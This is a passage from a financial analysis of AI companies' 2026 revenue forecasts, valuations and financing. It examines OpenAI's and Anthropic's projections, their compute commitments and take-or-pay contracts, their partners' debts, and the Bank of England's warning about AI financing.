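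The investor may have applied the 70% growth to the wrong number. Increasing $40 billion by 70% gives $68 billion, the figure that 信報 reports from September. But $40 billion was the figure for mid-August, halfway through the growth period, and it included the Microsoft income. For 70% growth from June to reach $50 billion, annualized revenue in June would have to have been about $29 billion.

OpenAI reported quarterly revenue of $10 billion, which is consistent with the lower figure, a $50 billion annual rate. If monthly revenue grew steadily by 70% over the quarter and reached $4.2 billion in September (a $50 billion annual rate), the quarter's total would have been $10.6 billion. With the same growth, reaching $5.8 billion in September (a $70 billion rate) would have brought the total to $14.8 billion.

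A mistake of this size in starting revenue carries through to every later year. A company that starts at $50 billion and grows 60% a year reaches $328 billion after four years, while one that starts at $70 billion reaches $459 billion. In October, OpenAI told investors that it expected annualized revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, the same figure they had taken for its current revenue.

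The forecast of full-year revenue is easier to check. In September, OpenAI expected $36 billion for 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. If first-quarter revenue was no higher than that, OpenAI took in at most $23.4 billion in nine months and needs at least $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter. Three months at September's rate would bring in $12.5 billion. OpenAI will therefore probably fall slightly short of $36 billion unless its revenue keeps growing, and EconoTimes now reports OpenAI's projection as about $35 billion.

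### OpenAI's rising forecasts

OpenAI's long-range forecasts have so far been too low, at least for their early years. In April 2025 the company told investors to expect $129 billion in revenue in 2029, a figure unrelated to HSBC's $129 billion. Its revenue in 2024 was less than $4 billion, so it would have to double every year for five years. The technology writer John Battelle called the projection "fantasy" in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (2025).

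If OpenAI's revenue had doubled every year from $4 billion in 2024, it would have been $8 billion in 2025, $16 billion in 2026 and $32 billion in 2027. Its revenue was $13 billion in 2025 and will be about $35 billion in 2026, about a year ahead of that pace. Battelle was right that companies rarely grow this fast, but OpenAI was an exception in those two years.

OpenAI has also raised its forecast for 2030 by 75% in less than a year:

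| When it became public | Forecast of OpenAI's 2030 revenue | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $200bn | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | $213–215bn | HSBC |
| February 2026 | over $280bn | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | $350bn | OpenAI |

OpenAI's November forecast assumed 2.6 billion users, 8.5% of them paying, according to Gizmodo. That is 221 million subscribers, a quarter fewer than in HSBC's model, but OpenAI expected only 7% less revenue than HSBC did. It was evidently counting on higher prices or more income from businesses and advertisers. The later figures come from Ghaffary (2026), *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, and the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, which summarises a Financial Times report on an OpenAI presentation.

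The September presentation also forecast total revenue of $840 billion for 2026 to 2030. If annual revenue grew at a constant rate from $36 billion to $350 billion, the total would be only about $760 billion, so OpenAI expects to grow fastest in the early years. A projection of $105 billion "by 2027" fits this pattern. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) points out that nobody has specified whether this is revenue for all of 2027 or the annual rate at some point that year. If revenue is still tripling, the two could differ by tens of billions of dollars.

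OpenAI has an interest in high forecasts because it shows them to potential investors. The Straits Times reported that in November the company was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI also has some reason for caution, because repeatedly missing its forecasts would make it harder to raise money later. HSBC has less at stake in OpenAI's success, though like any large bank it hopes to do business with technology companies, and its analysts were enthusiastic about AI in general.

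### Goldman Sachs on Anthropic

Goldman Sachs has the most optimistic forecast. It expects Anthropic to have revenue of $685 billion in 2030, about as much as Walmart, the world's largest company by revenue for most of the past decade, had in 2025. 信報's *高盛料2030年Anthropic營收將近7000億美元* reports that Goldman expects revenue to grow from $4.6 billion in 2025 to $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. Businesses would pay $586 billion of the 2030 total.

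Goldman is a lead bank on Anthropic's share sale (Stanciuc 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). It earns fees from the sale, and such fees are usually a percentage of the money raised. Its analysts gave the forecast to potential investors orally rather than in a published report, according to *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (鲍 2026). An oral forecast is harder to check afterwards and to hold against the bank.

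Anthropic's own forecast is lower than Goldman's. 鲍 reports that the company expected revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028, while the midpoint of Goldman's growth path between 2027 and 2029 is about $245 billion, a quarter more. Banks are rarely this much more optimistic than their clients, but Anthropic may have made its forecast earlier in the year, before its recent growth.

Anthropic looks likely to reach Goldman's revenue forecast for 2026. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026), so it needs another $18.8 billion in the last three. Its annualized revenue in October was $81 billion, or $6.75 billion a month, and three months at that rate would bring in about $20 billion. In June, PitchBook expected only $35–44 billion for the year.

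A second prediction for 2026 is still unresolved. In September, Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to pass $100 billion this year, according to 金融界's *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (2026). Annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October, and would end the year at $101 billion if it rose by the same amount in each of the next two months.

A correct forecast for 2026 is little evidence that the 2030 forecast is right, because Goldman made the 2026 forecast in November, when most of the year was over. To reach $685 billion in 2030, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow thirteenfold in four years, or about 90% a year. It grew 47% in the third quarter alone, equivalent to more than 350% a year, so Goldman does assume a sharp slowdown. But adding $100 billion of revenue is much harder than adding $10 billion, even for a fast-growing company.

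### Working backwards from a valuation

PitchBook calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify its May valuation of $965 billion, rather than predicting how much revenue it would have. PitchBook sells data and research to investors and has no role in the share sale, so it gains more from publishing interesting research than from a high share price.

Shares are worth the cash that a company will eventually have left for its owners, with a discount for the wait. PitchBook assumed that investors want 12% a year and that Anthropic's free cash flow will grow by 3% a year after 2030. If F is the free cash flow in 2030, and the cash flows before then are small, the standard formula gives

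value today = F × 1.03 / (0.12 − 0.03) / 1.12⁴

The first division gives the value in 2030 of all later cash flows, and the second discounts that value over four years. A value of $965 billion requires F to be about $133 billion. PitchBook estimates F at $120–135 billion and expects a mature Anthropic to turn 30–35% of revenue into free cash flow, so the company would need revenue between $345 billion ($120 billion / 0.35) and $450 billion ($135 billion / 0.30).

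PitchBook did not predict that Anthropic would reach that level. Its middle scenario had revenue of $250–350 billion in 2030 and a value of $550–875 billion, somewhat less than the price investors had paid. In its worst case, revenue was $150–200 billion and Anthropic was worth less than a third of that price.

The price has since gone up, and in November Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By the same formula, that requires free cash flow of about $193 billion in 2030, or revenue of $550–640 billion. Goldman's forecast of $685 billion is just above this range, so an investor would need to roughly accept the bank's revenue forecast to pay the price the bank was asking.

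But Goldman expects far less of that revenue to become cash. It forecasts free cash flow of only $33.6 billion in 2030, about 5% of revenue, because Anthropic will still be spending heavily on computing. Under PitchBook's formula, that supports a valuation of about $244 billion. The formula assumes 3% growth after 2030, which is too low for a company that would have grown 55% that year, so Goldman's forecast may well justify a much higher valuation. That extra value would have to come from profits after 2030, which depend on whether Anthropic can still hold off competitors.

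New Constructs, an independent research firm, valued Anthropic at only $150 billion and called the company's share sale the most ridiculous of 2026, according to 信報. New Constructs also has something to sell, and harsh criticism of a famous company attracts attention. The asking price is nine times its estimate, even though Anthropic's accounts are public.

### Whether the forecasts can all come true

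Forecasts for individual companies can each look reasonable but be impossible together. OpenAI expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and Goldman expects $685 billion for Anthropic, a total of more than $1 trillion. HSBC forecast $515 billion for the entire market, excluding Google's consumer business. Goldman's forecast for Anthropic's sales to businesses is one and a half times what HSBC expected all businesses to spend with all AI companies.

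HSBC made its forecast before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026, and it expected OpenAI's rivals in the business market to keep roughly the shares they had. It was right about ChatGPT's user numbers but didn't foresee which provider would earn the most from business customers. Its forecast for the total market now looks low too. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion, which would need to grow only about 48% a year to reach $515 billion by 2030.

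A market of more than $1 trillion would still be extraordinarily large. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to 信報's *AI丨Anthropic據報預料潛在營收超過30萬億美元*. OpenAI and Anthropic would together need more than 40% of that revenue.

The same article reports that Anthropic might tell investors its "total addressable market" exceeds $30 trillion. This is the revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer, and it is almost no help in predicting what the company will earn. Uber put its total addressable market at $6 trillion when it went public in 2019, by counting the value of nearly every journey by car or public transport. Its revenue in 2024 was $44 billion, or 0.7% of that.

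Whether a large forecast for business spending seems plausible depends mainly on what companies are paying for. If they buy AI as software, they pay for each employee. At $30 a month per employee, HSBC's forecast of $386 billion would require 1.07 billion employees, almost a third of the world's workers, and Goldman's forecast of $586 billion for Anthropic alone would require 1.6 billion. Many of the world's workers are farmers, builders and shop assistants who would have little use for an office assistant, so per-employee fees alone cannot produce this much revenue.

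If companies buy AI to do work that people would otherwise do, it makes sense to compare AI revenue with wages. The world's workers earn roughly $55 trillion a year, about half of all economic output. Goldman's $586 billion is about 1% of that, so optimists do not find it absurd. Anthropic already charges many customers by usage rather than per employee, so its revenue can keep growing after everyone who wants an assistant has one.

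But an AI company cannot charge the full wage for work that its rivals' models can also do. If competition holds the price to a tenth of what a person would cost, Anthropic's models would have to do $5.9 trillion worth of work at human wages, almost 11% of all paid work, to earn $586 billion. With little competition, Anthropic could charge half the wage and would need to replace only about 2% of paid work. A forecast of business revenue therefore contains an assumption about market power, even when the only stated assumption is how many companies will adopt AI.

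## How much debt the expected revenue can support

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about competition. If an AI company earns far more than expected, its shareholders get the extra profit and its lenders get only the agreed interest. If it earns far less, the lenders may not get their money back. A lender therefore cares more about how much cash will be left over in a bad year than about how large revenue could become.

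### What lenders look at

Debt capacity is the most a firm can borrow before lenders doubt that it can repay. Lenders usually start with cash earnings, meaning profit before interest, tax and depreciation (the accounting charge for wear on equipment). They compare the firm's total debt with its cash earnings, and its cash earnings with its yearly interest bill. The second ratio is called interest coverage, and it follows from the first:

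interest coverage = 1 / (debt as a multiple of cash earnings × interest rate)

A firm that owes three times its annual cash earnings and pays 8% interest earns about 4.2 times its interest bill. At 18%, it earns less than twice the bill, and one bad year could leave it unable to pay.

HSBC's forecast that OpenAI will have about $213 billion of revenue in 2030 can serve as an illustration. Suppose lenders will advance up to three times cash earnings, at 8%. The limit and both margins are invented for the example:

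| | 35% cash margin | 10% cash margin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $213bn | $213bn |
| Cash earnings | $75bn | $21bn |
| Most it can borrow | $224bn | $64bn |
| Yearly interest on that debt | $18bn | $5bn |

The company has the same 3 billion users in both columns, but market power lets it borrow another $160 billion. If lenders advance the $224 billion and competition then cuts the margin to 10%, the company would owe more than ten times its cash earnings of $21 billion. Interest would take $18 billion of those earnings, leaving very little to replace equipment or repay the loans.

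Lenders also rarely make loans against earnings that are four years away. OpenAI loses money today, so a limit of three times current earnings would allow it no debt. A company in that position can borrow only by offering something else, such as collateral, which is property the lender can seize and sell.

An AI company's most valuable equipment is its chips, and they make awkward collateral because newer chips quickly make them less valuable. Suppose a lender advances $70 million against $100 million of chips whose resale price falls 35% a year, and the borrower repays in four equal instalments:

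| End of year | Still owed | Value of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52.5m | $65m |
| 2 | $35m | $42m |
| 3 | $17.5m | $27m |
| 4 | $0 | $18m |

The chips are always worth enough to cover the debt, but only because the borrower repays so quickly. If it instead repaid everything at the end of the fourth year, it would owe $70 million against chips worth $18 million. Even with fast repayment, the lender could lose money, because borrowers tend to default in a slump, when other companies are selling chips too. If the borrower defaulted at the end of the first year and a slump had halved resale prices, the lender would recover $32.5 million of the $52.5 million it was owed.

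For this reason lenders also ask who has agreed to rent the chips, and for how long. A five-year contract with Microsoft can support a five-year loan almost regardless of what the chips would sell for. The value of the same contract with OpenAI depends on whether OpenAI can keep paying for all five years.

### HSBC's $207 billion gap

In November 2025 HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030. The bank expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on cloud computing and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030, as Lichtenberg reports, and it counted new contracts worth $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. Against these costs it set OpenAI's revenue and four other items:

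- $26 billion from Nvidia's promised investment and the sale of shares in AMD, another chip maker
- $24 billion of debt and equity facilities that OpenAI had not yet used
- $17.5 billion of cash and similar assets, as of mid-2025
- a $10 billion cash buffer, which adds to the need

The published components do not quite add up. The first three items total $67.5 billion. The accounts of HSBC's model also give cumulative free cash flow of $282 billion to 2030, but it is unclear whether OpenAI receives or loses this money. If OpenAI received it, subtracting everything from the $792 billion would leave a gap of $442.5 billion, more than twice HSBC's figure. That subtraction would also count the computing bill twice, since free cash flow is what remains after paying it.

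If OpenAI instead loses $282 billion, the gap is $282 billion − $67.5 billion = $214.5 billion, which is $7.5 billion, or less than 4%, above HSBC's figure. This reading is almost certainly right, because Lichtenberg says HSBC expected free cash flow to be negative. The buffer doesn't explain the difference, since adding it makes the gap larger, and no full reconciliation is public.

OpenAI's own forecast is similar. In a July 2026 presentation, the company expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI expected much more revenue than HSBC did, but also planned to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure. Five months earlier, it had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, which may have covered fewer kinds of spending. Higher expected revenue has so far led OpenAI to plan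 a bigger business, and it needs about as much outside money as before.

HSBC called borrowing to close the gap "possibly the most challenging avenue in the current market conditions". Oracle and Meta had just borrowed heavily to build data centres, and investors were becoming nervous about AI debt. The bank thought that in the worst case OpenAI could withdraw from some of its data-centre contracts. It expected large suppliers to be fairly flexible, since losing some business would be better for them than having OpenAI run out of cash.

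### Selling shares instead of borrowing

OpenAI has followed HSBC's advice, at least on its own balance sheet. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on property and equipment. In July, *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Bank of America had given OpenAI a credit line, the bank's first loan to the company. The $520 million would cover about four days of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss.

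OpenAI has raised almost all its money by selling shares. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Now Finance's *OpenAI融資目標據報削100億美元*. In the autumn it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after AI shares fell and some investors reduced their commitments. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the effort as falling short. If OpenAI gets the $20 billion, the two rounds will cover about half the cash it expects to burn by 2030.

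Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had expected. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Anthropic sold just over 5% of the company for more money than most companies could borrow. A company that can sell shares at that price has little reason to take on debt, which it must repay however the business performs.

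Anthropic has also used convertible notes, which suit investors who are unsure whether a company will dominate. These investors accept a lower interest rate than ordinary lenders would because they can convert the notes into shares and share in the gains if the company succeeds. They still have a lender's claim if it fails.

Ordinary borrowing may soon become easier for OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers were pressing both companies to win investment-grade credit ratings quickly. Such a rating means that a rating agency considers default unlikely. Many insurers and pension funds buy few bonds without one, so a good rating would let the companies borrow from a far larger market. Anthropic already has $14.8 billion in undrawn credit.

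### The partners' debts

OpenAI's suppliers and investors have done much of the borrowing that OpenAI avoided. By November 2025 they had borrowed about $58 billion and were negotiating another $38 billion, according to a Financial Times analysis described in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025). The investment company SoftBank, Oracle and the chip-rental company CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion, and the investment firm Blue Owl and the data-centre builder Crusoe had borrowed $28 billion. Banks were discussing the other $38 billion with Oracle and the data-centre company Vantage.

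Oracle has since raised more money, on expensive terms. In November 2026 it sold $9.9 billion of shares and about $10 billion of bonds at interest rates between 7% and 8.65%, and said it had all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract (EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026)). Oracle is also relying on suppliers to let it pay for equipment later, and on customers to pay in advance or bring their own hardware. These arrangements move part of the cost and risk to other companies without making the build-out cheaper.

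SoftBank's experience suggests that lenders want more than OpenAI shares as collateral. Its talks to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake stalled. In July 2026 it tried again and offered to guarantee the loan itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). By September about 20 banks had lent it $11.87 billion for its OpenAI investments (Webrazzi, 2026, *SoftBank, OpenAI yatırımları için 11,9 milyar dolarlık kredi sağladı*). If this is the same loan, as it appears to be, the banks lent readily once they could also claim on SoftBank's other assets.

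Adding SoftBank's loan and Oracle's bonds to the earlier total gives about $118 billion. This figure is rough because some of the $38 billion may never have been borrowed, and the partners may have repaid other debts or taken on new ones.

CoreWeave has less to fall back on and faces much harsher terms. In November 2025, insuring its debt against default cost about 6.4% a year, compared with about 1% for Oracle's, according to Edwards. A year later, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Suppose an investor can earn 5% safely and would recover 40% of their money in a default. An 18% yield would match the safe return on average if the chance of default were about one in six each year. Investors also want extra return for taking risk,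 so the chance they expect is probably lower, though still substantial.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic borrows little but has promised to buy an enormous amount of computing. Reports of the total range from $441 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they count different contracts:

- **$441 billion** is the part that Anthropic cannot cancel, 70% of seven contracts worth $630 billion in all (Tully).
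- **$475 billion** is the minimum for cloud computing alone. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion (Kahn).
- **Nearly $800 billion** is the approximate total for all computing commitments in the first version of the prospectus (Mowshowitz).
- **$895.4 billion** is the total in the version of November 2 (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).
- **$900.9 billion** is the total in the version of November 10. It covers all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

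Some reports also gave a figure of $518 billion, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a higher one. Both figures fall between the total for the cloud contracts alone and the total for the cloud contracts plus all the chip leases, so they probably include only some of the leases. None of these sources breaks down the $518 billion.

The largest total is the best measure of what Anthropic has signed, and the $441 billion is closer to what it would have to pay if business went badly. Sean notes that Anthropic expects to buy another $125–150 billion of computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. Adding that to the largest total would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

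### Why take-or-pay contracts act like debt

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay them the difference.

Suppose a company agrees to pay $10 billion a year for seven years for a data centre's computing. It could instead borrow $48.7 billion at 10%, buy the equipment, and repay the loan in seven equal yearly payments. Those payments would also be $10 billion:

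$48.7 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁷) = $10 billion

This ignores running costs and whatever the equipment is worth at the end. In both cases the company owes the same amount each year however many customers it has. The loan would appear on its balance sheet as debt from the first day, whereas a service contract usually appears only in the notes to the accounts. A lender who looked only at the balance sheet would think a company with the service contract was much safer than one with the loan.

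A borrower has to repay a loan even if the builder never finishes the data centre, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver on time. Suppliers can also be more forgiving than bondholders because they may be able to rent the capacity to someone else, though few others would want it in a slump.

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, or about one-fortieth of the $441 billion that Anthropic itself has promised. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering discounts to businesses that sign non-cancellable contracts for several years, which would also give lenders more certain revenue to lend against.

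Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. In the third quarter, it had about $11.3 billion of revenue left after subtracting all costs except computing and donations, an annual rate of $45 billion. Anthropic therefore has to grow or pay the difference out of savings.

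Those savings are large. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale raised that to about $213 billion. Suppose its revenue never rose above October's annual rate of $81 billion and its other costs stayed at the third-quarter level. It could then pay for computing with $58 billion a year from the business and make up the rest from savings:

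| | Owed for computing | Paid from the business | Taken from savings | Savings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2027 | $71bn | $58bn | $13bn | $200bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381bn | $189bn | $192bn | $9bn |

Anthropic could meet every payment until the end of 2030 without growing, though it would then be nearly out of money and still owe about $449 billion for later years. If a price war cut its revenue by a quarter, its savings would run out around the beginning of 2030. It could probably last longer in either case, because it can cancel some of the contracts.

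The result fits Amodei's description of Anthropic's planning. He said in December 2025 that the company has to order computing years before it knows what demand will be. Ordering too little would send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said it therefore plans for demand near the tenth percentile, a level it expects actual demand to exceed about nine times in ten. But Anthropic has so far made its forecasts in a very fast-growing market, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

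### Alphabet can borrow against search

Alphabet doesn't have to persuade lenders that Gemini will dominate anything. They can expect repayment from search advertising, which would still bring in a great deal if every AI project failed. Three times Alphabet's yearly operating profit of about $162 billion is $487 billion, more than double what OpenAI could borrow in 2030 with a 35% margin, and Alphabet could raise it now. (Its cash earnings are higher than its operating profit, but it would also have to subtract what it already owes.)

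The difference in interest rates is just as important. If Alphabet borrows at 5% and an AI company borrows at 9%, the AI company pays an extra $4 billion a year in interest on $100 billion borrowed for data centres. Google's cheaper chips would add to Alphabet's advantage.

If Alphabet's profits don't grow, its $487 billion of debt capacity would cover less than four years of cash shortfalls at its planned 2027 rate of spending. It evidently doesn't want to rely on debt alone, since it also sold shares in June.

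Large technology companies are borrowing much more than they used to. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle took on $121 billion of new debt in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, according to Edwards. The Bank of England expects large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. Neither figure gives Alphabet's share.

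### The Bank of England's warning

On November 26, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It judged that trouble in one market was now more likely to spread to others. The Bank put the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, including bonds, leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, at more than $4 trillion. Faisal lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

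The financing is hard to see partly because special purpose vehicles do much of the borrowing. These are separate companies, each set up to own one project, such as a data centre. The vehicle borrows the money to build, and a large technology company signs a lease or guarantees part of the debt. The technology company's balance sheet may show little of this until something goes wrong and the lenders call on the guarantee.

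Financing is circular when suppliers fund their own customers. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales, and the AI company can tell other investors that it has new backing and new equipment, though no outside customer has paid anything yet. If the AI company fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a buyer. A lender that trusted the AI company because of Nvidia's backing may then find that Nvidia is in trouble too.

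The Bank found that recent swings in AI shares had done little damage elsewhere and that the British financial system had been resilient. It did not predict a crisis, but it was concerned about what would happen if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, because so many loans and guarantees depend on the same expectations. Some lenders are already trying to reduce their exposure. Faisal reports that Citi and JPMorgan have been offering portfolios of AI-related loans to other investors.

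A credit squeeze would hurt every AI company, but it could also make the market more concentrated, because companies that burn cash would have to cut spending or sell themselves. OpenAI would have the most trouble raising $278 billion just after its suppliers' lenders had lost money.

### Whether debt can buy dominance

The argument for borrowing is strongest while chips and power are scarce. A company that reserves capacity for 2028 can serve customers whom its rivals have to turn away, and train larger models. Debt may also lead rivals to stay smaller, if they expect the borrower to expand aggressively. In 1986 the economists James Brander and Tracy Lewis showed that an indebted firm can gain from such expansion because its shareholders keep the gains if it works, while its lenders bear part of the loss if it doesn't.

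The advantage of borrowing to spend more mostly disappears if rivals do the same. Suppose a dominant AI company would be worth $746 billion and a merely competitive one $213 billion, and that borrowing and spending $50 billion raises a company's chance of dominance from 20% to 30%. The extra chance is worth 0.1 × $533 billion, or about $53 billion, which is $3 billion more than the company spent. If its main rival also borrows $50 billion and the chance falls back to 20%, both companies have the debt with no better chance of dominance. The leading companies are all reserving capacity at once.

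Depending on lenders can also give a richer competitor a reason to cut its prices. The economists Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein pointed out in 1990 that lenders protect themselves by cutting off a borrower whose results disappoint. The competitor can therefore lower its prices to hurt the borrower's results until the lenders stop funding it. Google, with its search profits and free assistant, is well placed to do this to OpenAI, whether or not it intends to.

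Debt changes who bears the loss if dominance doesn't come. The two values above are ten times the cash earnings in the earlier illustration, with margins of 35% and 10%. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely and the company needs $224 billion. It can borrow the money (leaving interest aside) or sell new shares at a fair price, which would give the new shareholders about 47% of the company:

| | Dominant | Competitive |
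|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $746bn | $213bn |
| Original owners' part, if it sells shares | $397bn | $113bn |
| Original owners' part, if it borrows | $522bn | $0 |
| Lenders' loss, if it borrows | $0 | $11bn |

Borrowing adds $125 billion to the original owners' gain if the company becomes dominant and costs them everything if it doesn't. In the competitive case, the company is still a good business, with $213 billion of revenue and 3 billion users, and it fails only because it borrowed as though it had a monopoly.

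On present evidence, the case against heavy borrowing looks stronger than the case for it. A provider can borrow to build capacity, but its competitors can raise money too, and nothing suggests that a lead in capacity lasts much longer than a lead in technology. Lenders seem to agree, since they have mostly required a claim against a company that has other income. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on selling shares, which makes a collapse less likely than if they had borrowed the same sums. But much of the risk remains because their take-or-pay contracts oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it.

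Debt has occasionally helped a loss-making company survive and become dominant. Amazon owed about $2 billion at the end of 2000, survived the dot-com crash and repaid its lenders. The telephone and internet companies that laid fibre-optic cable around the same time borrowed far more, on forecasts that internet traffic would grow enormously. Traffic did grow enormously, but so many companies had laid cable that prices collapsed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.
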